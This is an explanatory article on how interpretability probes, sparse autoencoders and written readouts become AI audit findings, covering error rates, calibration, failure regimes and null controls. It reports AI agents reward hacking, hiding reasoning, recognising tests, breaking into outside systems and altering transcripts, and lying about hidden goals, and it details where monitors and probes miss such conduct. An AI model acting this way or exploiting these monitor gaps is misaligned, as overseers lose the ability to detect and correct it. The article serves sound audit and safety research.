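# Failure regimes and calibration reporting for interpretability methods in AI audits

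## How a reading of a model's activations becomes an audit finding

An audit of an AI model ends in a claim about the model, such as that it cheats on its tests, that it pursues a goal its developers did not intend, or that it does neither. Auditors have mostly based these claims on the model's answers to tasks and on its chain of thought, the text in which many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A newer kind of evidence comes from the model's internal computation. A language model is a large neural network that computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment it processes, and whoever runs the model can record them. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what these numbers represent. Auditors now use its tools, which have their own failure modes.

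### Why auditors want evidence from inside the model

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained in December why the team now prefers work that can help safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning may be getting less informative, because more of their thinking doesn't appear in the text. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is the need to find out why models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

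Lindsey is arguing for his own team's work, but other evidence points the same way. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes several experiments. In one, Anthropic's researchers put hints in test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In another, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had one OpenAI model check another's records for violations. The checker missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor an explanation, and other researchers have found settings where seeing the reasoning helped the checker, so the 51% figure is weak evidence on its own. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the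 most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

Behavioural tests have a related problem, because a model may suspect that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

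These are reasons to want internal evidence, but people in the field doubt whether the tools are good enough to supply it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's ..." (quoted in Henry 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a personal blog post).

### From text to flag to claim

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a coding agent (a model that writes and runs programs by itself) engages in reward hacking, or getting a good score in a way the task's author did not intend. One of the agent's transcripts contains the sentence "The checker only looks for a results file, so an empty one will pass."

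The model splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each of its layers computes one activation, a vector of numbers, for each token. The auditor picks a layer and records the activation at the last token of the sentence. In a real model the vector has thousands of entries, but this invented example has three, x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.4).

A probe is a small classifier that turns such a vector into a score. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each entry by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant, which gives w·x + b. With weights w = (2, −1, 1) and constant b = −1, the score is 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.4 − 1 = 1.0. To find the weights and constant, people usually collect transcripts, label each as cheating or harmless, and run a training procedure to choose the w and b that best separate the two groups. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a cruder method: averaging a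 model's activations on inputs about cats and treating the direction of that average as the "cat" direction.

The auditor then needs a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a score of 1.0 raises a flag. A harmless sentence, in which the agent writes its real figures into the results file, might give x = (0.3, 0.5, 0.4) and a score of −0.5, which raises no flag. A common way to choose the threshold is to score a set of harmless examples and set it so that only a small share of them score above it. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), which studies harmful instructions to robots, applies this rule with a target of 1%. Each round of the experiment had only 40 to 47 harmless examples, so the rule amounted to flagging anything above the highest harmless score, and a single odd example could change the threshold. The paper describes the resulting rates as indicative only.

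A transcript may run to thousands of tokens, each with its own score, so the auditor must also decide how to combine the scores. Taking the highest score catches brief cheating, but it also makes a long harmless transcript more likely than a short one to exceed the threshold.

The last step is to turn flags into a claim. If the probe flags 65 of 1,000 transcripts, an auditor might write that the agent cheats 6.5% of the time. Similar figures have reached the public. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic ran a linear probe for test awareness on its Mythos model and found that the model knew it was in a test 8–17% of the time. To rely on such a figure, a reader has to believe that the probe responds to the concept and not to something that tends to accompany it, that the threshold suits these transcripts, and that the transcripts resemble the use the claim is about. The reader also has to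 know how often the probe is wrong.

### When the tool is a feature, a neuron or a written readout

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned dictionary. A feature's strength is calculated much as a probe's output is, typically as a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, with negative values set to zero. The SAE is trained to reconstruct activations accurately from few features, without being given concepts to detect. A person or another model then interprets each feature by looking at the text that activates it most strongly and the output words it promotes.

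Such labels can mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features, from a method related to the SAE, that both respond to the word "green" and look alike on the usual descriptions. Researchers asked a model for the colour of grass and suppressed each feature in turn. Suppressing the first changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second did not change it. The second feature concerns the numerical codes for colours, and suppressing it changed the model's answer to a question about the code for green. Anthropic presents this work as preliminary. It suggests that an auditor who finds a "green" feature active cannot conclude from that alone that the model was about to say "green".

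A neuron is a single entry of such a vector, so using one as a detector is equivalent to using a probe with a weight of 1 on that entry and 0 everywhere else. Early researchers hoped to find one neuron per concept but gave up because neurons seemed to work in combination. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has reopened the question by estimating that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function, often with minor related ones. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi describes the dispute that followed and concludes that the work is good but somewhat oversold. Even if the estimate holds, a neuron with minor functions will still raise false alarms when used as a detector for its main one.

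Some tools produce text instead of a score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training two copies of a model together. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a passage of text, and the other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not explicitly reward text that is true to the activation, though the paper reports that the text becomes more informative as training continues. A simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, produces single words, some of them spurious. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes a version that filters those out. With either tool, the auditor, or a model standing in for the auditor, reads the output and decides whether it describes cheating. This decision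 takes the place of a threshold on a score, and its error rates can be measured only after someone has written down the rule for making it.

### Counting the errors

Go back to the 1,000 transcripts and suppose that careful human review has settled which ones contain cheating.

| | Cheating | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

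The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the probe flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Prevalence is the share of all cases that are real, here 2%. Precision is the share of flags that are real, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. Even with these rates, the probe produces about three false alarms for every real find, and it flags 6.5% of transcripts, more than three times the share that contain cheating. If 200 of the 1,000 transcripts contained cheating, the same TPR and FPR would give 160 correct flags and 40 false ones, a precision of 80%. Precision depends on the population as much as on the probe, so a precision measured on one population doesn't carry over to another.

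AUROC is calculated from the scores themselves. Pairing every cheating transcript with every harmless one gives 19,600 pairs, and the AUROC is the share in which the cheating transcript scores higher, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Papers often report AUROC because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but an auditor has to choose one, and a monitor with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at that threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that combined activations with observable behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.957 on one dataset. It caught 64% of the real cases with the FPR held to 5% and 74% at 10%, short of the 80% minimum set in advance for both. The monitor still beat one without activations, so the activations did improve performance.

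The columns of the table also depend on a decision about what counts as a real case. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tries to predict from activations which families of physics questions a model answers by a shortcut. Sensitivity to the shortcut comes in degrees, so the study needed a cut-off for "sensitive". A cut-off of 0.1 gave 87 positives and an AUROC of 0.724, while the preregistered cut-off of 0.5 gave 70 positives and an AUROC of 0.731. Another cut-off in the range tested gave an AUROC of 0.782, which the paper could have reported instead if the cut-off had been chosen after seeing the results.

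### Three meanings of calibration

People who work on these tools use "calibration" for three different checks.

A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), converts a probe's score into a probability, so the example's score of 1.0 becomes 0.73. Probability calibration means that these probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 73% of all cases assigned 0.73 should be real. A reliability diagram shows how closely they match by plotting the assigned probability against the observed frequency. A good AUROC doesn't show that the probabilities are calibrated, because multiplying the weights, the constant and the threshold by three leaves every flag and the AUROC unchanged but raises the example's score to 3.0 and its probability to 0.95.

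Threshold calibration tests whether a probe's threshold gives the intended false positive rate (FPR). The auditor picks a nominal FPR, say 5%, sets the threshold on a calibration set of harmless examples, and then measures the realized FPR on new data. The two rates can differ. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, one threshold set for 10% had a realized FPR of 11.4%. A probe can pass this test even if its probabilities are meaningless, because the test uses only the order of the scores.

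The third meaning is testing the tool on a case where the answer is already known. Researchers create such cases by deliberately planting a flaw in a model, which is then called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), for example, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams who did not know what it was to investigate. A model organism serves as a positive control. If the tool can't find a flaw that is known to be there, its failure to find one in another model is weak evidence that the other model has none. A success shows that the tool can find this flaw in this model. It doesn't provide an FPR, and a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

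An audit report that says only "the probe was calibrated" could mean any of these.

### What the auditor wants the reading for

How much each kind of error matters depends on the use. In screening, an auditor runs a tool over many transcripts and sends the flagged ones to a person. Probes suit this because they add little computation to running the model, and Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents them as a way to detect reward hacking in real time and at scale. The ongoing burden is false alarms. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which studies probes that detect when a model misuses its software tools, reports that a threshold low enough to catch 90% of the errors gives a false positive rate of about 34% on average for models with 70 billion parameters and 50–60% for models of about 8 billion. At 34%, a probe would flag 3,400 of every 10,000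 correct tool calls for review. Reviewers can dismiss these false alarms, but they never see the errors the probe misses.

Prevalence hardly matters when investigating a single incident, because everyone already knows that something happened. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done. As Henry points out, they had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board to work from, and METR found that the agents had altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. As far as the published reports show, nobody read the model's activations. If the investigators had, the main risk would have been a wrong explanation, which leads a developer to repair the wrong thing. An investigator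 who looks through thousands of features on one transcript will find some that seem to fit almost any story. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their written readouts for this kind of investigation in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and checked what they found with independent methods.

Certification is the most demanding use of a tool, because the auditor claims that something is absent on the evidence that the tool raised no flag. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Goodfire is to analyse model internals, and Apollo Research is to assess several claims quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. The first claim depends heavily on the second. A tool with a TPR of 64% misses a single real case more than a third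 of the time, so a clean record is weak evidence. The TPR must also hold for the kind of case the certificate covers, which the auditor may never have seen. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in ordinary use, and describes auditor agents that alter tasks and environments until a model misbehaves. OpenAI also uses the resulting failures to test whether its safeguards would detect them, and an auditor could test a probe in the same way.

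## How to state the conditions under which a method fails

An error rate describes how a method performed on the cases used to test it. The rate may differ on other cases, and anyone who relies on the audit needs to know when to expect that and what the mistakes will look like. A failure regime is a stated, checkable condition under which a method gives wrong answers of a known kind.

The probe for cheating by a coding agent can fail when transcripts get longer. Suppose the auditor scores each transcript by its highest-scoring token and sets the threshold so that 5% of harmless transcripts exceed it. Later the agent takes on bigger tasks, which make its transcripts four times as long. Each transcript is now like four short ones in a row, each with its own chance of exceeding the threshold. If the parts are independent, a harmless transcript stays below the threshold with probability 0.95⁴,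 or about 81%, so the false positive rate rises from 5% to about 19%. An auditor can record this failure condition in six fields.

| Field | What it states | Entry for the coding-agent probe |
|---|---|---|
| Claim affected | The sentence in the audit that could be wrong | "The agent cheats in 6.5% of transcripts" |
| Triggering condition | A property of the model, the inputs or the set-up that others can check | Transcripts are longer than those behind the threshold |
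| Direction of the error | Misses, false alarms, or a figure that is too high or too low | More false alarms, so the share is too high |
| Size | How large the error gets | At four times the length, an FPR of about 19% instead of 5% |
| Tell | A sign of trouble in the results | Flagged transcripts are longer than unflagged ones |
| Clearing check | A test that lets the auditor keep the claim if the tool passes | The FPR on harmless transcripts of the new length is still near 5% |

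An auditor can look for the trigger before running the tool, but the tell appears only in the results. The tell doesn't prove that the method has failed. Flagged transcripts may be longer because the agent really does cheat more on long tasks, and only the clearing check can determine whether that is the reason. The direction of the error determines which claims it undermines. For example, extra misses undermine a claim that cheating is rare, while extra false alarms do not.

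The usual alternative is a general caveat. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the limitations in 16,067 limitations sections from ACL and EMNLP, two large conferences on language processing. The share of sections mentioning limited scope rose from about 30% in 2020 to over 65% in 2025. The fastest-growing type of limitation is that the authors tested only certain models and that their findings "may not generalize to larger models". In 2025, the median section had 139 words, and the average one covered about three kinds of limitation. In 90 papers from that year, the section contained no stated limitations, in some cases because the authors had presented them as future work.

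The caveat "may not generalize to larger models" names a condition, but it doesn't tell a reader whether to expect misses or false alarms, how many, or what to measure to find out. Makers of medical tests have to be more specific. FDA's *In Vitro Diagnostic Device Labeling Requirements*, the US rules for tests on samples such as blood, ask for "known interfering substances", so a laboratory knows what to check for. Interpretability has a precedent in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), on methods that score how much each part of an input contributed to an output. It pairs choices that papers leave unstated with the failures they cause. For example, a method based on the gradient (how much the output changes when the input changes slightly) is uninformative where the output has levelled off, and adding up gradients along a path of inputs fixes this.

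A single average error rate has the opposite weakness, because it gives how often the method fails but not under which conditions. The probe in the earlier example caught 16 of 20 cheating transcripts, a TPR of 80%. Suppose the agent described its trick in words in 15 of them and only wrote code in the other 5. The probe might have caught all 15 with a description and 1 of the 5 without. If an auditor then used it on an agent that rarely explains itself, the TPR would be close to 20%. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that four metrics for grading machine-written descriptions of features became unreliable under different conditions, which their mean scores hid.

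### Nulls and positive controls

Most tells and clearing checks rely on comparing results with a positive control, such as a model organism, or with a null, the range of results a tool gives when the thing being tested for is absent.

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis, which identified parts of its brain as predicting emotion. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an equivalent for language models. It gives BERT, a small language model, random weights, so that the model has learned nothing, and runs it on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the activations still correlate with whether the review is positive, at the usual level of statistical significance, and a probe trained on them does better than chance. Correcting for the number of correlations tested removes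 some of these false positives. Other results clearly beat chance but don't beat the same method on a random network, so the paper recommends using randomized networks as the null. Twenty randomized versions can be enough, since a result that beats them all has a p-value of 1/21, just under 0.05. The warning applies to other methods too. In *LLMs Explain't* (2026), a technique called property inference scored highly even on random or corrupted features.

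Sometimes a null leaves a finding intact but changes what it is evidence for. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to detect whether a model had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. The signal was 15.9 standard deviations outside ordinary variation between training runs. With random directions in place of the SAE's learned ones, it was 16.4. The detection holds up, but it isn't evidence that the SAE's features are meaningful. The control used only one random dictionary.

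Features can pass a test that every null fails and still fail a second test, as *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows with SAE features from two small Pythia models. A feature passed the first test if some particular next word was more than four times as common when the feature was active as in the text overall. All 16 nulls, which included random directions and scrambled features, failed. The researchers then removed 405 passing features one at a time to see whether predictions of the associated word suffered more than other predictions. This happened for 45% of them, against 0.5% of comparison features with similar activity.

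The removal test might have missed real effects in the other 55%, so the researchers also ran it on positive controls, directions constructed to influence a given word. With the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the controls, and 40% of that model's features passed. With the larger model, the controls often had the wrong effect, so a feature's failure there is hard to interpret. The 90% figure probably overstates how often the test detects real effects in features, since a direction built to influence a word is likely to have a stronger effect than a typical feature.

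### A positive control that did no better than chance

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six measurement faults from a research program on how models refuse requests. Each fault produced a plausible number instead of an error message. For each, the paper gives the failure as it first appeared, the sign that revealed it, a protocol for avoiding it and a check on the fix, so it is a good template for the six fields. The program used four models with public weights: OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B.

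One question was whether the direction in activation space that separates refusing from complying lies in a "moral subspace", a three-dimensional space spanned by differences between average activations on texts with different moral content. The test is the projection fraction, which is the length of the direction's component in the subspace divided by the direction's total length. It is 1 for a direction inside the subspace and 0 for one at right angles to it.

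A projection fraction means little until one knows what a random direction would get, and that depends on how many dimensions the activations really use. The participation ratio estimates this number:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance of the activations along one principal direction (an eigenvalue of their covariance matrix). If three directions have a variance of 1 and the rest have a variance of 0, PR is 3²/3 = 3. If the variances are 10, 0.1 and 0.1, PR is 10.2²/100.02, or about 1.04, because nearly all the variation is along one direction.

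In OLMo, the participation ratio (PR) was only 14.7 at the marker token just before the model's reply, although the activations have thousands of entries. It was 40 or more at tokens carrying the request. In a space of d equally used dimensions, a random direction has a projection fraction of about √(3/d) on a three-dimensional subspace, which is 0.03 when d is 4,000 and 0.45 when d is 14.7.

Reblitz-Richardson generated random directions with the same covariance as the activations to serve as the null, and 95% of them scored below 0.557. The positive controls were moral directions, held out one at a time and projected onto the moral subspace. They scored 0.40 to 0.47 and would have failed the test themselves, so a low score for refusal could not show that refusal lies outside the moral subspace.

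The paper's claim that the moral directions scored below random ones is slightly too strong. The 0.557 is the 95th percentile for random directions, and the rough formula gives 0.45 for a typical one. The control therefore did about as well as chance, and the test is uninformative whether the control scored at chance or below it.

At this token, the paper's preferred measure is the cosine between the refusal direction and the direction for moral judgement (1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles). In OLMo the cosine was 0.10, against a null of 0.41. The paper treats this measure as unaffected by the projection problem. But a cosine of 0.3 would also have fallen below the null, so this measure also needs a positive control before a low value can show that the directions are unrelated.

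PR works as a trigger because an auditor can compute it before running the test, but it is hard to estimate well. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that it is highly biased in small samples, and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes how noise raises it and limited sampling lowers it. Reblitz-Richardson at first treated any position with a PR below 30 as invalid, but with 64 samples PR can't exceed 63, and a healthy position may get only 22 to 29. The revised rule compares PR with its value after shuffling each activation entry separately across texts, which destroys the correlations. At the token before the reply, PR was 4–8% of the shuffled value in all four models. Even this rule gave one false warning, on GPT-OSS, where the positive control scored 0.53 and the null was 0.48. Reblitz-Richardson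 therefore treats the positive control as decisive.

### Faults in a null, an attribution and a comparison

The largest single entry of the activation vector holds 59% of the variance in Qwen, 32% in Llama and 1.4% in OLMo. When one entry dominates, random directions with the same covariance as the activations nearly all point along it, so they are similar to one another and to any subspace that includes it. The null for the moral subspace rose to 0.92 in Qwen but was only 0.36 in Llama. The null for the cosine between two directions was 0.995 in Qwen, 0.90 in Llama and 0.26 in OLMo. Hardly any real relationship could exceed a null of 0.90 or higher. A dominant entry also inflates raw similarities, such as the cosine of 0.90 between Qwen's directions for ethics and morality.

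The main remedy is to standardize by dividing each entry by its standard deviation, which raised PR from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. Another is to remove the dominant entries. In one test of the refusal direction, the two remedies gave opposite answers. After standardizing, refusal scored 0.20 and the controls 0.10, but after removal refusal scored 0.21 and the controls 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that adjusting the null cannot fix this, and that the researcher has to measure at another token or with another prompt format. The choice of token also matters for Llama's dominant entry, which is a problem at tokens carrying the request. At the token before the reply, Llama's null was 0.148, and standardizing lowered it only to 0.114.

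Another fault was in attribution, which divides an effect among a model's parts. A language model keeps a running vector for each token, and every layer adds to it through attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and through a block called an MLP. The sum of all the parts' contributions to the refusal direction, divided by the actual total, should be 1. In OLMo it was 3.05, which passed the program's quality check because the check only required a value of at least 0.90.

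The sum was wrong because OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 rescale each block's output before adding it to the running vector, and the calculation omitted this step. Including it brought the sum to 0.9999. Dividing all the original figures by three would not have corrected them, because the rescaling differs between layers. The MLPs' share of the total rose from 0.23 to 0.384 after the correction, so an investigator who used the original figures could have blamed the wrong part of the model.

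The depth fault produced a difference between Llama and OLMo. The experiment swaps activations between matched requests, which either adds harmful content to a request or removes it. The score A is positive when adding harmful content affects refusal more than removing it does. At layer 16, A was 0.82 for Llama and −0.20 for OLMo, a difference of 1.03 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 1.61. Removing harmful content had a consistent effect on Llama at layers 8, 12 and 14 but almost none at layer 16, which suggests that the outcome was already fixed by then. The layer 16 result therefore made it look as though Llama could be pushed into refusing but not out of it. At layer 12, A was −0.28 for Llama and −0.54 for OLMo, a difference of 0.26, for which the paper gives no confidence interval. Matching the depth removed most of the difference and left no clear evidence for the rest, but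 it didn't show that the models are the same.

These are the four faults in the six fields:

| | Narrow position | Saturated null | Missing rescaling | Unmatched depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim affected | "Refusal lies outside the moral subspace" | "This direction is no closer to the subspace than chance" | "This part of the model produces the refusal" | "Llama's refusal works in one direction only, unlike OLMo's" |
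| Triggering condition | Activations at the token vary along few directions | One entry holds much of the variance | The model rescales block outputs before adding them | The models fix the outcome at different layers |
| Direction of the error | Misses | Misses, and raw similarities that are too high | Total too high, shares distorted | Difference too large |
| Size | Control at 0.40–0.47, null at 0.557 | Null of 0.92 for the subspace in Qwen | 3.05 instead of 1 | 1.03 instead of 0.26 |
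| Tell | Positive control below the null | Null close to its maximum | Sum far from 1 on either side | An intervention works at earlier layers but not at this one |
| Clearing check | Control above the null at the token used | Same answer after standardizing and after removing dominant entries | Sum between 0.90 and 1.10 with rescaling included | Difference persists at a layer before either outcome is fixed |

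The evidence for these entries comes from one research program and four models, and the paper demonstrates each fault on only one or two of the models. The attribution fault, for instance, appeared only in OLMo. The reported sizes are therefore examples of how large the error can be, and an auditor would have to measure them again on another model. The paper also covers only faults that someone noticed, so it can't be used to estimate how many its protocol misses. At least one error went unnoticed until after publication. An earlier paper from the same program reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones, but the ratio fell to about 2 after a correction for the scale of the activations. A fresh rereading revealed the error, and Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim that the protocol would have prevented it.

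*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) includes a journal of defects in its own code, and the most damaging were those that gave plausible results. In one case, the program calculated distances with too few digits. The obvious check was to repeat the calculation, but this used the same number of digits, so the answers agreed and the faulty figures looked right.

### The regimes an auditor must consider

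Failure regimes fall into six groups: faulty instruments, wrong targets, unfamiliar inputs, wrong thresholds, too little data and deliberate evasion. One measurement can fall into several groups at once. An auditor should consider every group, even if some entries only record that nobody has tested for that kind of failure.

A tool has the wrong target when it responds to something that merely accompanies the concept. The forum post *probing is not enough a validity audit for any probe* describes a probe that was meant to detect whether a model believed it was being monitored, but that tracked the text of the prompt. Experiments that change activations can go wrong in a similar way. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), the companion paper on the program's scientific results, reports that pushing Llama's activations along a "harm" direction reversed 23% of its replies.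 In a later control with pushes of equal size, Reblitz-Richardson found that the harm direction reversed no replies, while random directions reversed as many as 61% or 83%, depending on the strength of the push. The reversed replies were therefore not evidence of an effect specific to harm.

A probe may have learned the right concept on its training data and still fail on inputs in an unfamiliar language, format or task. An instrument is faulty when the measuring procedure distorts the result, and some of these faults leave no trace in the reported numbers. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) reports finding such faults in its own code. A wrong threshold can spoil a detector whose scores are good. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), detection of one family of attacks on Llama-2 rose from 11.4% to 100% as the realized false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

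Too little data is easy to overlook when the result looks clean. In one experiment on GPT-OSS, Reblitz-Richardson inserted reasoning that excused a harmful request, to see whether the model would switch from refusing to complying. It switched in 0 of 7 cases. Resampling the data many times, the usual way to get a confidence interval, gave an interval of zero width, because resampling seven failures always gives seven failures. The zero width was a sign that the sample was too small. Reblitz-Richardson estimated that the true rate could have been as high as 43%, and in a later run with excuses of graded strength, the strong ones changed the outcome in 6 of 10 cases.

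Collecting more data doesn't always narrow a wide confidence interval enough to be useful. In Llama, swapping activations changed refusal erratically, and the confidence interval for the ratio of interest ran from −2.3 to 4.9. Llama already refused 83–100% of the harmful requests, so refusal had almost no room to increase. Reblitz-Richardson calculated from saved results that no feasible number of extra cases would narrow the interval enough. The same swap changed Llama's moral judgements consistently, so the intervention worked and the problem was the choice of outcome.

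*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* groups failures differently. Its "estimation error" includes too little data, and its "claim mismatch" covers much of what an auditor would call a wrong target. It has two more categories: explanations that fit the model poorly, and incompatible explanations that fit equally well. These two matter most when an auditor wants to explain an incident, and less when the tool only raises a flag. The paper has no separate category for thresholds, which an auditor has to choose, or for people who try to defeat the tool. Error rates measured on ordinary traffic do not bound the error rate when someone is trying to avoid detection.

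## When a probe measures something other than its label

A tool's error rate is measured against labels, so wrong labels give a wrong rate. At low prevalence, a few wrong labels are enough to distort it. In the example of 1,000 transcripts, the probe caught 16 of the 20 that contained cheating, a TPR of 80%. Suppose the reviewers had mislabelled 1% of the 980 harmless transcripts as cheating. The "cheating" group would then hold about 30 transcripts, of which the probe would flag 16 or 17, so the measured TPR would fall to about 55% even though the probe had not changed.

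Random mistakes like these make a good probe look bad, but a bad probe can score well when the training and test labels share the same mistakes. For example, if the reviewers label every transcript that mentions the checker "cheating" in both sets, a probe that detects mentions of the checker will get a perfect score.

A reviewer can usually tell from a coding agent's files whether it cheated. Auditors also want to detect deception, but the correct label for deception depends on what the model believes and intends.

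### Deception without agreed examples

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack the examples they would need to test such a detector. The paper focuses on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Labeling a transcript as strategic deception requires knowing that the model acted because of the effect on someone's beliefs. An opossum that plays dead fools predators by reflex, while a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice is probably closer to the opossum, so a detector that works on it may not work on a model that deceives strategically.

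In principle, researchers can tell the two apart by changing the situation and checking whether the behaviour adapts. That requires knowing what the model believes in each version, which the paper's case studies show is difficult.

One case study concerns role-play in MASK, a widely used set of honesty tests. In one scenario, the model is a secret service agent whose facility has had a security incident, and the president asks whether the documents are still secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, which MASK would count as dishonest, but it also described itself snapping to attention, as if it were writing a story. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. All except Gemma found most parts of MASK much less plausible than prompts from real applications. Smith and colleagues concede that the question may have made the models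 consider that the scene was fictional.

In another case study, the researchers told Gemini in its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) that it was Qwen, a model from another company. "I am Qwen" is a lie if judged by what Gemini normally says about itself. But telling it to stop role-playing did not make it call itself Gemini again, although the same request nearly always worked on the MASK characters and on a prompt that began "Pretend you are". They conclude that the plain prompt probably changed Gemini's belief, which would make the answer honest. Gemini could also have simply been obeying the prompt, which, unlike "Pretend you are", gave it no role to drop. Because the results fit both explanations, nobody can confidently label the answer as honest or as a lie.

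MASK also misses some deception. In one scenario, a visitor asks a church's assistant whether the staff know of any rodents. The model said that they did, then invented reassuring details, such as that the animals kept away from the sanctuary. MASK checks only whether the model contradicted the statement that the staff know, so it marked the reply as honest. If a probe flagged this reply, the flag would count as a false alarm. This problem matters less for MASK's original purpose of comparing models' overall honesty.

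### Testing for lies instead

In their dataset Liars' Bench, Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) avoid the question of intent by testing for lying, which they define as stating something that the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues see advantages in this, because lies are easier to elicit than strategic deception and an auditor could question a model after a task and run a lie detector on its answers. But the definition still depends on belief. It isn't clear whether a false sentence in a role-play is a lie, and a model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase may treat the wrong answer as the right one in that context. Smith and colleagues consider the approach promising but don't think it solves the labelling problem.

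Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, have since tried to specify when one may say that a model believes a statement. Any of three conditions is enough:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a software tool.
- The model makes the statement once the researchers remove a pressure to deny it and change nothing else.
- The model did well in training that it could only have done well in by absorbing the statement.

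Smith and colleagues' dataset of 163,016 transcripts relies mainly on the first condition, because anyone can then check a label against the text. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, counting a label as wrong when Claude Fable 5, applying a similar definition, disagreed with it. The estimate therefore can't show whether the definition is right. Some of the transcripts come from MASK, so the role-play problem remains. The second condition assumes that removing the pressure doesn't change the belief, and the Qwen case puts that assumption in doubt. For the third condition, they cite research in which training on invented documents implanted some beliefs but not others.

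The most persuasive result in *Telling FIBS* comes from two model organisms that give the same denial of a hidden goal, though only one of them is lying. With the written reasoning left out, their transcripts have the same structure, yet a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, flagging 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. The wording can't explain this separation. However, training may have made the two models differ in other ways, and a single pair can't rule out that the probe responded to one of those differences.

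Researchers can also train a model to supply the label. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that outputs a special marker when it judges a prompt to be part of a test, but leaves this judgement out of its written reasoning. The model serves as a positive control, and linear probes, the Jacobian lens and Activation Oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations) all failed to predict the marker reliably. The paper acknowledges that the model's awareness is not entirely hidden, because the marker is an outward sign of it.

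### Two labels that agree in training

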